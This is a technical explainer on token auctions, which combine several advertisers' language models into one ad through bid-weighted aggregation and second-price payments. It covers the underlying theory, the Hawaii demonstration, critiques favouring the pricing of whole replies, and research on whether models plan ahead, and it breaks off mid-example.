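# Token auctions: combining several agents' preferences in one language-model output

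## How a token auction combines several language models

In a token auction, several parties use language models to write one text together, and they pay for their influence over it. Each party supplies its own model and a monetary bid. The text grows one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the auctioneer blends the models' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to higher bids. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the procedure, mainly for online advertising.

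Four of the five authors worked at Google Research, and the fifth, Haifeng Xu of the University of Chicago, was a visiting researcher there. Duetting and colleagues posted the first version in October 2023 and the latest in July 2024. In between, the paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2024 Web Conference, out of 2,008 submissions, according to UChicago CS's *Haifeng Xu Wins Best Paper Award at Leading AI Conference*. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2025), by the same five authors, restates the model and its rationale for an AI conference.

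Search engines already auction space for finished ads. In classical sponsored search, the platform ranks these ads by bid times quality and puts them in numbered slots. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of trainable rules for collective decisions, compares this with the token auction, in which the advertisers' models write a single ad together.

Duetting and Zuo (2025) motivate the auction with an example in *Mechanism design for large language models*, a plain account for Google's research blog. A user searches for "Vacations in Hawaii", and the page has space for one ad. Two fictitious advertisers, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort, want the space, and each has a language model that writes ads. The airline's model offers "Fly to Hawaii with Alpha Airlines", and the resort's offers "Enjoy the beauty of Hawaii at Beta Resort". The space could simply go to the higher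 bidder, but the same traveller needs both a flight and a room, and a language model can write one ad for flying to Hawaii with Alpha Airlines and spending a week at Beta Resort. Some rule then has to settle how prominent each advertiser is in the shared ad and what each pays. Duetting and Zuo add that the example is not an announcement of any change to Google Ads. They also mention a use outside advertising, in which a company's stakeholders have models that draft a joint report.

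### The ideas it draws on

A language model can be treated as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "Mechanism Design for", a model might assign 80% to "Large" and 20% to "Generative". A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Only the text carries over from one step to the next. Models often write worse when the program always takes the most likely token, so an auction over their output should also produce probabilities.

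Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome. The designer does not know what the participants want, so the rules must lead self-interested people to reveal enough of it. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder gets it and pays the second-highest bid. If the item is worth $10 to Ann and the best rival bid is $7, Ann pays $7 whether she bids $8, $10 or $50. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, so she can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her.

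The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over tokens t,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. With p = (0.6, 0.4) and q = (0.2, 0.8), KL(p‖q) is about 0.38 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.33. KL(p‖q) becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under p, but it is much less sensitive to q giving high probability to a token that is unlikely under p. Pre-training, the long first stage in which developers fit a model to text from books and the web, minimises a loss of this kind.

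Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes later in training. People judge a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function r to those judgements, then adjust the model to increase its reward. A KL penalty of strength β keeps the adjusted model close to the starting model. The best compromise between reward and penalty gives each continuation y the starting model's probability of y multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

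### The auction, step by step

Duetting and colleagues call each party an agent. In the Hawaii case, the agents are the two advertisers, each with its own language model.

1. Everyone knows the prompt, and the auctioneer can query every agent's model. Each agent i submits a single non-negative number, its bid b_i, which stays the same throughout.
2. The auctioneer runs each model on the text so far. Agent i's model returns a next-token distribution p_i, the agent's preferred distribution.
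3. An aggregation function q(b, p) turns all the bids and preferred distributions into one distribution.
4. The auctioneer draws the next token from that distribution.
5. A payment function sets what each agent owes for this step, given the bids, the preferred distributions and the token.
6. The auctioneer appends the token to the shared text and goes back to step 2, until the end token comes up.

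Duetting and Zuo work through one step with three agents. The shared text so far is "Mechanism Design for". Agent 1's model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Large" and 0.2 to "Generative", agent 2's assigns 1 to "Large", and agent 3's assigns 1 to "Generative". The agents bid 1, 2 and 2 respectively. If the aggregation function is a bid-weighted average, "Large" gets a probability of (1 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.56 and "Generative" gets 0.44. The simplest payment function charges each agent its own bid. The payment rule that Duetting and Zuo favour is based on the second-price auction and is more complicated.

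Each agent in a token auction submits one number. The textbook alternative asks every participant for a full valuation, which is a price for every possible outcome, and computes the best outcome from those valuations. Dütting and colleagues give several reasons against it. A bidder in an ordinary auction can say what an item or set of items is worth, but the outcome here is a probability distribution over an entire vocabulary, and nobody can write down a value for every such distribution. The agent's language model cannot do so either, because it outputs only the distribution it is trained to output, and valuing all the others is a strictly harder problem than the one it was trained to solve. Queries to large models are also expensive, and the token auction needs nothing from the models beyond the distributions they produce anyway.

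The auctioneer cannot infer from an agent's preferred distribution and bid how the agent ranks two distributions when neither is its favourite. The paper makes a deliberately weak assumption about which comparisons an agent can make, and derives most of its incentive theory from that assumption.

The auction works on tokens, although an advertiser cares about the finished ad. The 2023 paper defends this choice on the grounds that language models themselves neither plan ahead nor reason about whole texts. It argues that a model already compresses its owner's complicated preferences over texts into a series of next-token distributions, so an auction may as well use them in that form.

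The token auction depends on a large assumption, stated openly by Duetting and colleagues, that the auctioneer has access to the agents' true models. Agents may bid strategically, but they are assumed not to submit models altered to exaggerate their preferences and pull the average toward them. Duetting and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. Because the workings of language models are opaque, they find it implausible that an advertiser could distort next-token probabilities at one step in a way that reliably makes the whole text better for itself. No theorem supports this judgement, and doubts about it are part of the case for pricing whole replies.

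### Two ways to average

To choose an aggregation function, the authors ask what it should minimise. They add up how far the output q lies from each agent's preferred distribution, weighted by bids:

Loss(q) = Σ_i b_i · distance(p_i, q).

KL divergence is an obvious candidate for the distance, since developers train language models with it. Its two directions give two different rules. Let B be the sum of the bids.

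Take KL(p_i‖q) first. The logarithm of the quotient splits into ln p_i(t) minus ln q(t), and the first part does not involve q, so it has no bearing on the choice. What remains is

−Σ_t [ Σ_i b_i p_i(t) ] ln q(t) = −B Σ_t m(t) ln q(t), where m(t) = Σ_i b_i p_i(t) / B.

Here m is a probability distribution, the bid-weighted average of the preferred distributions. By Gibbs' inequality, −Σ_t m(t) ln q(t) is smallest when q equals m, so the best output is this average. This is the linear rule used in the three-agent example.

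Now turn the divergence round and use KL(q‖p_i). The loss becomes

B Σ_t q(t) [ ln q(t) − ln g(t) ], where ln g(t) = Σ_i b_i ln p_i(t) / B.

The function g is a weighted geometric mean of the agents' probabilities, and its values generally add up to a number Z that is less than one. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, g/Z, and the loss equals B · KL(q‖g/Z) − B ln Z. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q = g/Z. This minimizer is the log-linear rule, which averages the logarithms of the agents' probabilities, weighted by bids, then exponentiates and rescales the result to sum to one.

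Both rules reproduce, without any training, a model that a developer could have trained for all the agents at once. Suppose that each agent's model comes from pre-training on the agent's own dataset and fits it perfectly, so that p_i gives the frequency with which each token follows the text so far in that data. A developer now pools the datasets, counts each in proportion to its owner's bid, and trains one model on the lot. That model learns the pooled frequencies, which are the output of the linear rule. (The match is exact if the datasets differ only in how texts continue and share the same mix of beginnings.)

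If all the agents adjust the same initial model f_0 with the same penalty β but different rewards r_i, the log-linear rule gives the same model as RLHF on the bid-weighted average reward r̄. Each agent's preferred distribution is proportional to f_0 · e^(r_i/β), so averaging the logarithms with the bids as weights gives a distribution proportional to f_0 · e^(r̄/β), which is also the result of RLHF on r̄. This equivalence holds for one step of generation, with a reward for a single next token. Developers usually reward complete answers, in which case applying the rule token by token may not produce the same text as training on the averaged reward.

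For example, let p_1 = (0.6, 0.4) and p_2 = (0.2, 0.8), with equal bids. The linear rule averages them to get (0.4, 0.6). The log-linear rule takes the geometric means, √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.346 and √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.566, and divides each by their sum, 0.912, to get about (0.38, 0.62).

The two answers are close because both agents give both tokens a substantial probability. They differ much more when one agent gives a token almost none. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the airline's model gives "Alpha" a probability of one half while the resort's gives it one in ten thousand. With equal bids, the linear rule gives "Alpha" 25% and the log-linear rule gives it 1%. Under the log-linear rule, the airline would have to outbid the resort by more than seven to one to get back to 25%, so a low enough probability works almost as a veto. In the three-agent example above, the log-linear rule fails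 because each of the two tokens has probability zero from at least one agent, which leaves nothing to rescale. That failure comes from the example's round numbers, since real models normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

The linear rule can require less computation than the log-linear rule. To draw a token under the linear rule, the auctioneer can pick one agent at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and run only that agent's model. The log-linear rule needs every model at every step. Sampling this way saves less when the auction charges second-price payments, because calculating them requires every agent's distribution anyway. The linear rule is also monotone, unlike the log-linear rule, meaning that raising its bid never gives an agent a distribution that it ranks below the earlier one or cannot compare with it.

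### The Hawaii demonstration

Duetting and colleagues tried both rules on a custom version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They needed a custom version that exposed the probabilities at each step, because off-the-shelf chatbots return finished text. They used the same model for both advertisers, with a different instruction for each, rather than training separate models. In each instruction, the researchers told the model that it was an expert at naturally combining two ads and asked for a one-sentence ad. One agent's ad was for a flight to Hawaii with Alpha Airlines, and the other's was for a vacation there at the Beta Resort.

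With two agents only the ratio of the bids matters, so a single number describes each setting: the first agent's share of the total, b_1/(b_1 + b_2). The authors ran nine shares from 1 down to 0 and printed the text for each. They did the same for two competitors, a Gamma Hotel and the Beta Resort. These are the brands that appear in the printed ads:

| First agent's share | Airline and resort, linear | Airline and resort, log-linear | Rival lodgings, linear | Rival lodgings, log-linear |
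| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alpha | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.75 | both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.6 | both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.55 | both | Alpha | Gamma Hotel | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.5 | both | both | "Gamma Resort" | Gamma Hotel |
| 0.45 | both | both | "Beta Hotel" | Beta Resort |
| 0.4 | both | Beta | Gamma Hotel | Beta Resort |
| 0.25 | Beta | Beta | Beta Resort | Beta Resort |
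| 0 | Beta | Beta | Beta Resort | Beta Resort |

In the co-marketing case, as the airline's share of the bids falls, the ad goes from promoting the airline alone, to promoting both companies, to promoting the resort alone, as intended. The reported changes occur at shares of 0.75 and 0.4 under the linear rule, and at 0.5 and 0.45 under the log-linear rule. The joint ad, which is the scheme's main attraction, therefore appears over a much wider range of bids under the linear rule.

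The results are less tidy in the competing case. The log-linear rule switches directly from one lodging to the other, but the linear rule, near equal bids, advertises a "Gamma Resort" and then a "Beta Hotel", neither of which exists. This may happen because the linear rule in effect picks a model at random to write each token, so the hotel's model can supply "Gamma" and the resort's model can then add "Resort". At a share of 0.4, the linear text still names the Gamma Hotel even though the resort is now the higher bidder, which is expected because an agent with 40% of the weight should get its way fairly often.

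The tables support only limited conclusions. Both rules define probabilities, but the tables show one text per setting. A share of 0.4 might produce the Gamma Hotel in half of all runs or in a twentieth of them, and the thresholds in the airline case could move if someone ran the program again. The tables do not test the incentives, because they include no payments and no advertiser chose a bid. They do not measure quality either. Several of the ads promise things that appear in neither agent's instruction, such as a week's stay for $1000, 20% off all flights and a free fourth night, and a real advertiser would object to that. The instructions also told the model to combine two ads, which must account for some of the joint ads. Since the agents differ only in their prompts, not in their datasets or rewards, neither of the two accounts of training used to justify the rules strictly applies.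 Duetting and Zuo call the exercise a "proof of concept", which seems right. Xu's remark to UChicago CS that the method performs very well on Bard goes further than the printed texts can support.

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported measurements for a different token-level auction. This auction also draws each token from a weighted mixture of advertisers' models, but as the text grows, the weights shift towards the advertisers whose models made the chosen tokens likely, and a single advertiser wins the placement at the end. Liu and colleagues simulated it on real commercial search queries about workouts, vacations and cars, with three advertisers for each topic, and used a model's predictions in place of actual ad values. Revenue was 0.83 on their scale, against 0.75 for the best alternative, which generates each advertiser's preferred reply first and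 then holds a second-price auction. Welfare, which subtracts a penalty for straying from the platform's ordinary text, was 0.52 against 0.51, and rated text quality was about equal to that of the best alternative. These figures do not apply to the 2023 rules, because Liu and colleagues have advertisers report a value for every possible next token, much the kind of report that Duetting and colleagues thought unrealistic to ask for. In practice, a model that the platform trains on advertising feedback would compute these values for the advertisers.

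## The case for pricing each token: monotonicity and second-price payments

Duetting and colleagues argue that the auctioneer can set sensible prices without asking the agents how much they value each distribution. They assume only comparisons between distributions that hardly anyone would dispute, and look for aggregation functions and payments that work for every agent whose preferences agree with those comparisons.

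### Comparisons an agent can make

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution over two tokens is p = (0.6, 0.4). The agent surely prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both give the first token too much probability and (0.8, 0.2) gives it even more. But we can't tell from p how the agent ranks (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2). The even split is closer to p, but (0.8, 0.2) gives more probability to the token the agent favours, and an advertiser whose brand name is that token might prefer it.

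Duetting and colleagues call the resulting partial ranking robust preferences. Agent i weakly prefers q to q′ if, for every token t,

either p_i(t) ≤ q(t) ≤ q′(t) or q′(t) ≤ q(t) ≤ p_i(t).

To rank above q′, q must assign every token a probability at least as close to the agent's preferred one as q′ does, and the two must not lie on opposite sides of it. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so most pairs of distributions remain unranked, which makes the assumption a safe one. An agent that measures dissatisfaction by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), or by KL divergence in either direction, agrees with every comparison in the ranking.

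### Two requirements and a theorem

Payment monotonicity means that, with the other bids fixed, an agent pays at least as much under one bid as under another exactly when it likes the resulting distribution at least as much. Without this property, an agent could look for a bid that gets it a better distribution for less money.

Consistent aggregation requires that if a bid of 5 gives an agent a strictly better distribution than a bid of 3 against some set of rival bids, it gives a distribution at least as good against every other set. An agent then knows which of its bids is stronger without guessing what its rivals will do.

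Monotone aggregation means that a higher bid always gives the agent a distribution it weakly prefers. A designer loses almost nothing by requiring this, though it looks far more demanding than consistent aggregation. Theorem 3.5 of the paper shows that relabelling each agent's bids can turn any mechanism with consistent aggregation and payment monotonicity into one with monotone aggregation and payment monotonicity, without changing the distributions or payments.

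For example, an auction that weights each agent by 1/(1 + b_i), so that low bidders have more influence and pay more, can satisfy both requirements. If we treat 1/(1 + b_i) as each agent's new bid, this auction is the ordinary linear rule.

The proof has two steps. Lemma 3.6 states that an aggregation function admits a payment rule with payment monotonicity if and only if each agent can rank every pair of distributions it can reach by changing its bid. Payment monotonicity forces such a ranking because, of any two payments, one is at least as large as the other. For the other direction, Duetting and colleagues allow only rational bids, so an agent can reach only countably many distributions. They go through these one by one, giving each a rational number between those already assigned to the distributions ranked below and above it. This is always possible because another rational number lies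 between any two. The numbers can then serve as the payments.

Lemma 3.7 extends the ranking from distributions to bids. Under consistent aggregation, rivals cannot reverse the order of two of an agent's bids, so each agent has a single ranking of its own bids. If each agent's bids are numbered from weakest to strongest in this ranking, an aggregation function that takes these numbers as input is monotone.

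The relabelling may depend on all the preferred distributions, which change with every token, so agents could hardly carry it out while a text is being written. The theorem is useful to the designer, who can consider only monotone rules. Duetting and Zuo describe it as a "design space reduction".

### The linear rule passes and the log-linear rule fails

Let S be the sum of the other agents' bids and m the bid-weighted average of their preferred distributions. Under the linear rule,

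q(b_i) − p_i = S/(b_i + S) · (m − p_i).

When agent i raises its bid, every token's deviation shrinks by the same factor and none changes sign. The linear rule is therefore monotone.

Suppose the log-linear rule combines p_1 = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and p_2 = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Both agents want the first token to have probability 0.5. With equal bids, the geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9. Rescaling gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9), so the first token gets a probability of about 0.56, more than either agent wants. This happens because the averaging lowers the total probability of the two tokens on which the agents disagree, and the rescaling moves part of the lost probability to the token on which they agree.

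Suppose agent 2 bids 1 and agent 1 raises its bid from 0 to 1. The output probabilities move closer to the ones agent 1 prefers for the second and third tokens but further from them for the first, so agent 1 cannot rank the distributions that result from its two bids. By Lemma 3.6, no payment rule can give the log-linear rule payment monotonicity. Relabelling the bids does not help, because the two distributions remain unranked under any labels.

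The failure requires at least three tokens. With two, a higher bid always moves the log-linear output towards the agent's preferred distribution. The failure also depends on how cautious robust preferences are. If an agent's dissatisfaction is instead KL(q‖p_i), the divergence that the log-linear rule minimises, a higher bid never gives it a distribution it likes less, because giving the agent more weight can never increase its own term in the minimised sum. Duetting and colleagues still consider the log-linear rule reasonable for such agents.

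### Stable sampling and the critical bid

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. A token auction has no winner in this sense, since a higher bid only shifts the token probabilities. Duetting and colleagues recover a winning threshold by fixing the randomness before looking at the bid.

With the other bids held fixed, a token is under-represented for an agent if its probability when the agent bids zero is at or below the agent's preferred value, and over-represented if it is above that value. Under a monotone rule, as the agent raises its bid, the probability of an under-represented token never falls, the probability of an over-represented token never rises, and neither passes the agent's preferred value.

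Let r be the random numbers used to draw a token. The sampling is stable if, for every fixed r, raising the agent's bid changes the token at most once, from an over-represented token to an under-represented one. The bid at which the token changes is the critical bid, θ_r.

The usual way of sampling does not have this property. A program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token on whose stretch r falls. Suppose the other agents' average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the agent wants only the third token, and r = 0.3. Under the linear rule, the program picks the first token while the agent's share of the bids is below 25%, the second between 25% and 62.5%, and the third above that. An agent that raises its share from below 25% to somewhere between 25% and 62.5% therefore pays to replace one unwanted token with another. Sampling from the linear rule takes less computation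 if the program picks an agent at random and runs only its model, but this can also fail, because the chosen agent's own model sometimes produces a token that is over-represented from that agent's point of view.

Theorem 3.12 shows that every monotone rule has a stable sampling for any one agent with robust preferences. The construction uses two random numbers. It compares the first with the total probability of the under-represented tokens, which rises with the bid, to decide which group the token comes from. It uses both numbers to pick one candidate from each group, with probability proportional to how fast each token is gaining or losing probability at the bid where the choice switches groups. The candidates do not depend on the agent's actual bid, so the bid only decides which of the two is output.

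The agent pays nothing if the over-represented candidate is selected. If the under-represented candidate is selected, the agent pays θ_r, which is zero if the same token would have appeared anyway. An advertiser therefore pays only when its bid has improved the outcome, and it can see the token it would otherwise have got.

### A worked example

Return to the two agents with p_1 = (0.6, 0.4) and p_2 = (0.2, 0.8), each bidding 1, under the linear rule. The output is (0.4, 0.6). If agent 1 bids b while agent 2 bids 1, the second token has probability

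0.4 + 0.4/(1 + b).

This falls from 0.8 at a bid of zero to 0.6 at a bid of 1. The auction can draw r uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose the second token if its probability exceeds r, and the first token otherwise.

At r = 0.7, agent 1 would get the second token if it bid nothing. The probability of that token drops to 0.7 when b = 1/3, so agent 1's critical bid is 1/3. With two agents, the same sampling is stable for agent 2 as well, which gives these payments:

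| r | Token chosen | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | second | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | second | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | first | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | first | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 pays only for draws between 0.6 and 0.8. Solving 0.4 + 0.4/(1 + θ) = r for θ and integrating over those draws gives an expected payment of 0.4(ln 2 − 1/2), or about 0.077. Agent 2's expected payment is the same. If agents paid their bids, each would pay 1.

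Any stable sampling gives the same expected payment. Proposition 3.13 expresses it through distances, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences:

z_i(b_i) = ½ ∫₀^{b_i} [ ‖q(b′) − p_i‖₁ − ‖q(b_i) − p_i‖₁ ] db′.

In the example, agent 1's distance at a bid of b′ is 0.8/(1 + b′), and the integral again equals 0.4(ln 2 − 1/2).

The latest version that Dütting and colleagues posted prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would have the auctioneer pay agent 1 about 0.077. The error is in the last line of the proof, which replaces the total probability of the under-represented tokens with a distance but doesn't change the sign, even though the distance falls as that probability rises. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) identify the error and derive the corrected formula in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*. Novikov (2026) also prints the corrected order in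 *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, and remarks that it keeps payments non-negative. The 2025 extended abstract by Dütting and colleagues describes the critical bid in words and gives no payment formula. The mistake affects only the formula, since the critical bids define the payments.

For the linear rule, the integral has a simple solution. If D is the total variation distance between agent i's preferred distribution and the other agents' average, the expected payment is

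z_i = D · S · [ ln(1 + b_i/S) − b_i/(b_i + S) ].

The payment for each word is proportional to how much the agents' models disagree about it. When all the models predict the same next word with the same probability, nobody pays for that word, however high the bids. The platform therefore earns money only on words where the models disagree.

### What the prices guarantee

Under a monotone rule with second-price payments, an agent who bids more gets a distribution it likes at least as well and pays at least as much for it. This holds for every agent with robust preferences and does not require money values, but it does not determine how much an agent should bid.

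Truthful bidding in the usual sense requires a further assumption, that each unit by which the output gets closer to p_i in total variation is worth v_i to the agent. The payment then matches Roger Myerson's 1981 formula for auctions in which each bidder has a single private value, with the total probability of the under-represented tokens replacing the probability of winning. Bidding v_i is then the agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the example, with v_1 = 1 and agent 2 bidding 1, agent 1's expected gain after payment is about 0.104 if it bids 0.5, 0.123 if it bids 1 and 0.094 if it bids 2.

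This result can fail for other values that fit robust preferences equally well. Suppose agent 1 values probability on the first token at 1 per unit up to 0.3 and at 0.1 per unit from 0.3 to 0.6. It still prefers every step towards p_1. Its best bid is 1/3 if agent 2 bids 1, but 2/3 if agent 2 bids 2, so no single bid is best against every bid agent 2 might make. Novikov summarises the theory as an equivalence between incentive compatibility and monotone aggregation. If incentive compatibility means that truthful bidding is optimal, this is more than Duetting and colleagues prove.

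Liu and colleagues achieve strategyproofness, meaning that truthful reporting is each advertiser's best choice whatever the others do. They assume that every advertiser has a money value for every finished reply. In their auction, an advertiser that has been truthful so far does best to remain truthful at each later token. To keep an advertiser's reports consistent, the platform checks that the values it reports for the possible next tokens combine to the value it has already reported for the text so far. The 2023 theory does not assume money values for replies, so its guarantee is weaker. Duetting and Zuo add that their results cover a single step of generation, not the effect of a bid on later tokens.

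Stable sampling also has a limit when several agents look at the same draw. Duetting and colleagues give an example with two agents who both want (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and a monotone rule with these outputs:

| | Agent 1 bids 0 | Agent 1 bids 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 2 bids 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Agent 2 bids 1 | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |

When both agents bid zero, half of the draws give the first token. If agent 1 raises its bid first, these draws must switch to the third token, and they stay there when agent 2 raises its bid. If agent 2 raises its bid first, the other half gives the third token, and the first half must later switch to the fourth. Both orders end at the same pair of bids, where each draw can give only one token, so no sampling is stable for both agents.

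The auctioneer can still charge everyone correctly on average. It can draw the token in any valid way and charge each agent its own average critical bid for that token. In the worked example, agent 1 would pay about 0.193 whenever the first token came up. The scheme loses some of its appeal, because agent 1 would pay even on draws where it would have got the first token without bidding.

### From rational to real bids

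Restricting bids to rational numbers makes no practical difference, but economists normally model bids as real numbers. The proof of Theorem 3.5 requires listing the possible bids one by one, which is impossible for real numbers. In February 2026, Woodruff and colleagues reported an extension to real bids, produced with the help of an AI model. Song Zuo, one of the token auction's inventors, and David Woodruff gave the 2023 paper to an internal version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of proof in parallel. Its first proofs were rough. The researchers had it review its drafts and stepped in when its suggestions were misleading or mathematically doubtful. The model also extended the stable-sampling theorem without being asked, and wrote the full technical text with human suggestions and minor corrections.

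The extension of Theorem 3.5 assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous preferences, no ties between different distributions, and a Borel-measurable aggregation function (a mild regularity condition). Robust preferences are continuous and have no ties. An agent that judges distributions by KL divergence does have ties, because many different distributions are equally far from its favourite. Breaking these ties by a fixed order of tokens would make the preferences discontinuous. The new proof replaces the counting of distributions with a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu that represents continuous rankings on a numerical scale.

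These assumptions are not quite enough. The proof ranks an agent's bids by the distributions they produce against one fixed set of rival bids, but two bids can produce the same distribution against that set and different ones against another. Suppose two agents want opposite tokens. For any x between 0 and 1, a bid of x gets agent 1 its token if the rival bids less than x, and a bid of 1 + x gets it the token if the rival bids x or less. Bids above 2 always succeed, and whoever gets its token pays 1. This auction satisfies every stated assumption. Any relabelling must give 1 + x a higher label than x, because the outcomes differ when the rival bids exactly x, and both labels must be lower than those for any larger x. Each x would therefore need its own gap on the number line, but there are uncountably many values of x and room for only countably many gaps. The proof would work if a single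 set of rival bids distinguished every pair of bids that ever lead to different outcomes.

The extended stable-sampling theorem also requires right-continuity, meaning that if the output distribution jumps as a bid rises, a bid exactly at the jump gets the new distribution. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling can produce a monotone mechanism without this property, so their results do not guarantee second-price payments for every mechanism that the extended Theorem 3.5 is meant to cover. Neither problem affects the linear rule, which needs no relabelling and changes continuously with an agent's bid as long as at least one other agent bids more than zero.

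## The case for pricing whole replies instead

A token auction charges advertisers for each word as the text grows, although they care about the finished ad. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) object that an advertiser can pay for the start of a text whose continuation drops or negates its message, that advertisers can misreport their models, and that an advertiser's spending grows with the length of the text. They propose generating several complete replies, asking what each is worth to each advertiser, and using those values to choose a reply and set the charges.

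### Paying for half a sentence

Soumalias and colleagues call the danger of an unwanted continuation the exposure problem. In their example, an airline pays for the words "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via..." but fails to get its own brand name as the next token. A rival's name could follow instead. A later "not" can also reverse the meaning of words the airline has paid for.

Second-price payments make the problem smaller than the example suggests. An agent pays for a token only if its bid changed the draw, so the airline pays nothing for an opening that the other models would have written anyway. But it still pays for "cheapest flights", which a hotel's model is unlikely to write. Those words are worth little to the airline unless its name follows them.

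The objection about length has a similar partial answer, since routine wording on which the models agree costs almost nothing. The total still rises with every disputed token. In the previous section's example, agent 1 paid about 0.077 per token in expectation, so ten such tokens would cost 0.77 and a hundred would cost 7.7. The platform therefore earns more from wordy ads, but an advertiser that makes money from clicks earns no more from a click on a long ad than on a short one, and the 2023 design does not cap its spending.

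Duetting and colleagues defend token pricing by arguing that a model distils its owner's preferences into next-token distributions. That argument depends partly on their claim that models do not plan ahead.

### Do language models plan ahead?

Later research contradicts the claim that language models never plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote that line, and when the researchers altered the representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

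In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for the same thing in the open Qwen-3 models. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that comes later. The model with 14 billion parameters usually wrote "an" when it should, partly because of internal features that represented "accountant". Switching those features off made "an" less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a". In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead.

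In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found large differences between models of similar size. They copied the internal state at the line break from a run heading for one rhyme into a run heading for another. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though their states at the line break also contained information about the coming rhyme. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout.

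So some models plan, mostly over short distances. This is consistent with the idea of distillation, since a plan to write "accountant" raises the next-token probability of "an". But the plan depends on the same model writing the next word too. An airline's model gives "book via" a high probability because it would then write "Alpha Airlines", but in a token auction another model may supply the name. The more a model plans, the less its next-token distribution reflects what its owner would want in a text that others help to write, and the worse the exposure problem becomes.

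Reasoning models plan their answers in a written chain of thought. If each advertiser's model reasons privately, the auction merges next words that come from different plans. If the auction merges the reasoning too, advertisers pay for words that the user may never see. Reasoning models also make whole replies harder to price, because the probability of a reply depends on every chain of thought that could have led to it, and one pass over the reply isn't enough to compute that.

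### The profit from exaggerating

Under the published payment formula, an agent could benefit on a single token by misreporting its model, although Duetting and colleagues find useful misreporting implausible. The two agents in the worked example, with p_1 = (0.6, 0.4), p_2 = (0.2, 0.8) and b_2 = 1, illustrate this under the linear rule. Without agent 1, the first token has a probability of 0.2, which agent 1 would like to raise to 0.55.

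If agent 1 reports its model honestly, it has to bid 7, because (7 × 0.6 + 0.2)/8 = 0.55. Its expected payment is 0.4(ln 8 − 7/8), or about 0.48. If it reports (0.9, 0.1) instead, a bid of 1 produces the same output, because (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and the expected payment is 0.7(ln 2 − 1/2), or about 0.135. The table adds two more cases. All the figures are calculated from the corrected formula, not taken from experiments.

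| Reported distribution | Bid | Probability of first token | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | 1 | 0.40 | 0.077 |
| (0.6, 0.4), honest | 7 | 0.55 | 0.482 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.135 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.155 |

With the most extreme report, agent 1 gets exactly the distribution it wants, which no honest bid can achieve unless agent 2 bids nothing. If each unit of probability is worth 1 to agent 1, its gain after payment is about 0.245, twice the 0.123 it can get by being honest.

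The general strategy is to exaggerate one's true preference in the direction away from the other agents' preferences. To do this precisely, an agent needs to know the other agents' average, but Duetting and colleagues' formal model assumes that every agent's language model is public knowledge. A cruder version works without that knowledge. In the Hawaii demonstration, the agents shared one model but had separate instructions, so an advertiser could ask for its brand name in every sentence.

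The remaining defence is that a better distribution at one step may not lead to a better text. That is possible, and nobody seems to have measured it, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from distillation. If an agent's next-token distribution expresses its preferences over the whole text, getting closer to that distribution at every step should help. If it doesn't, the robust preferences that the incentive theory relies on lose much of their meaning.

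### Merging words and merging replies

Combining the agents' models one token at a time can also give a different result from combining their probabilities for whole replies. Suppose a reply has two tokens, and both agents give A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After A, one agent gives x a probability of 0.9 and y 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. After B, both agents give the same probabilities.

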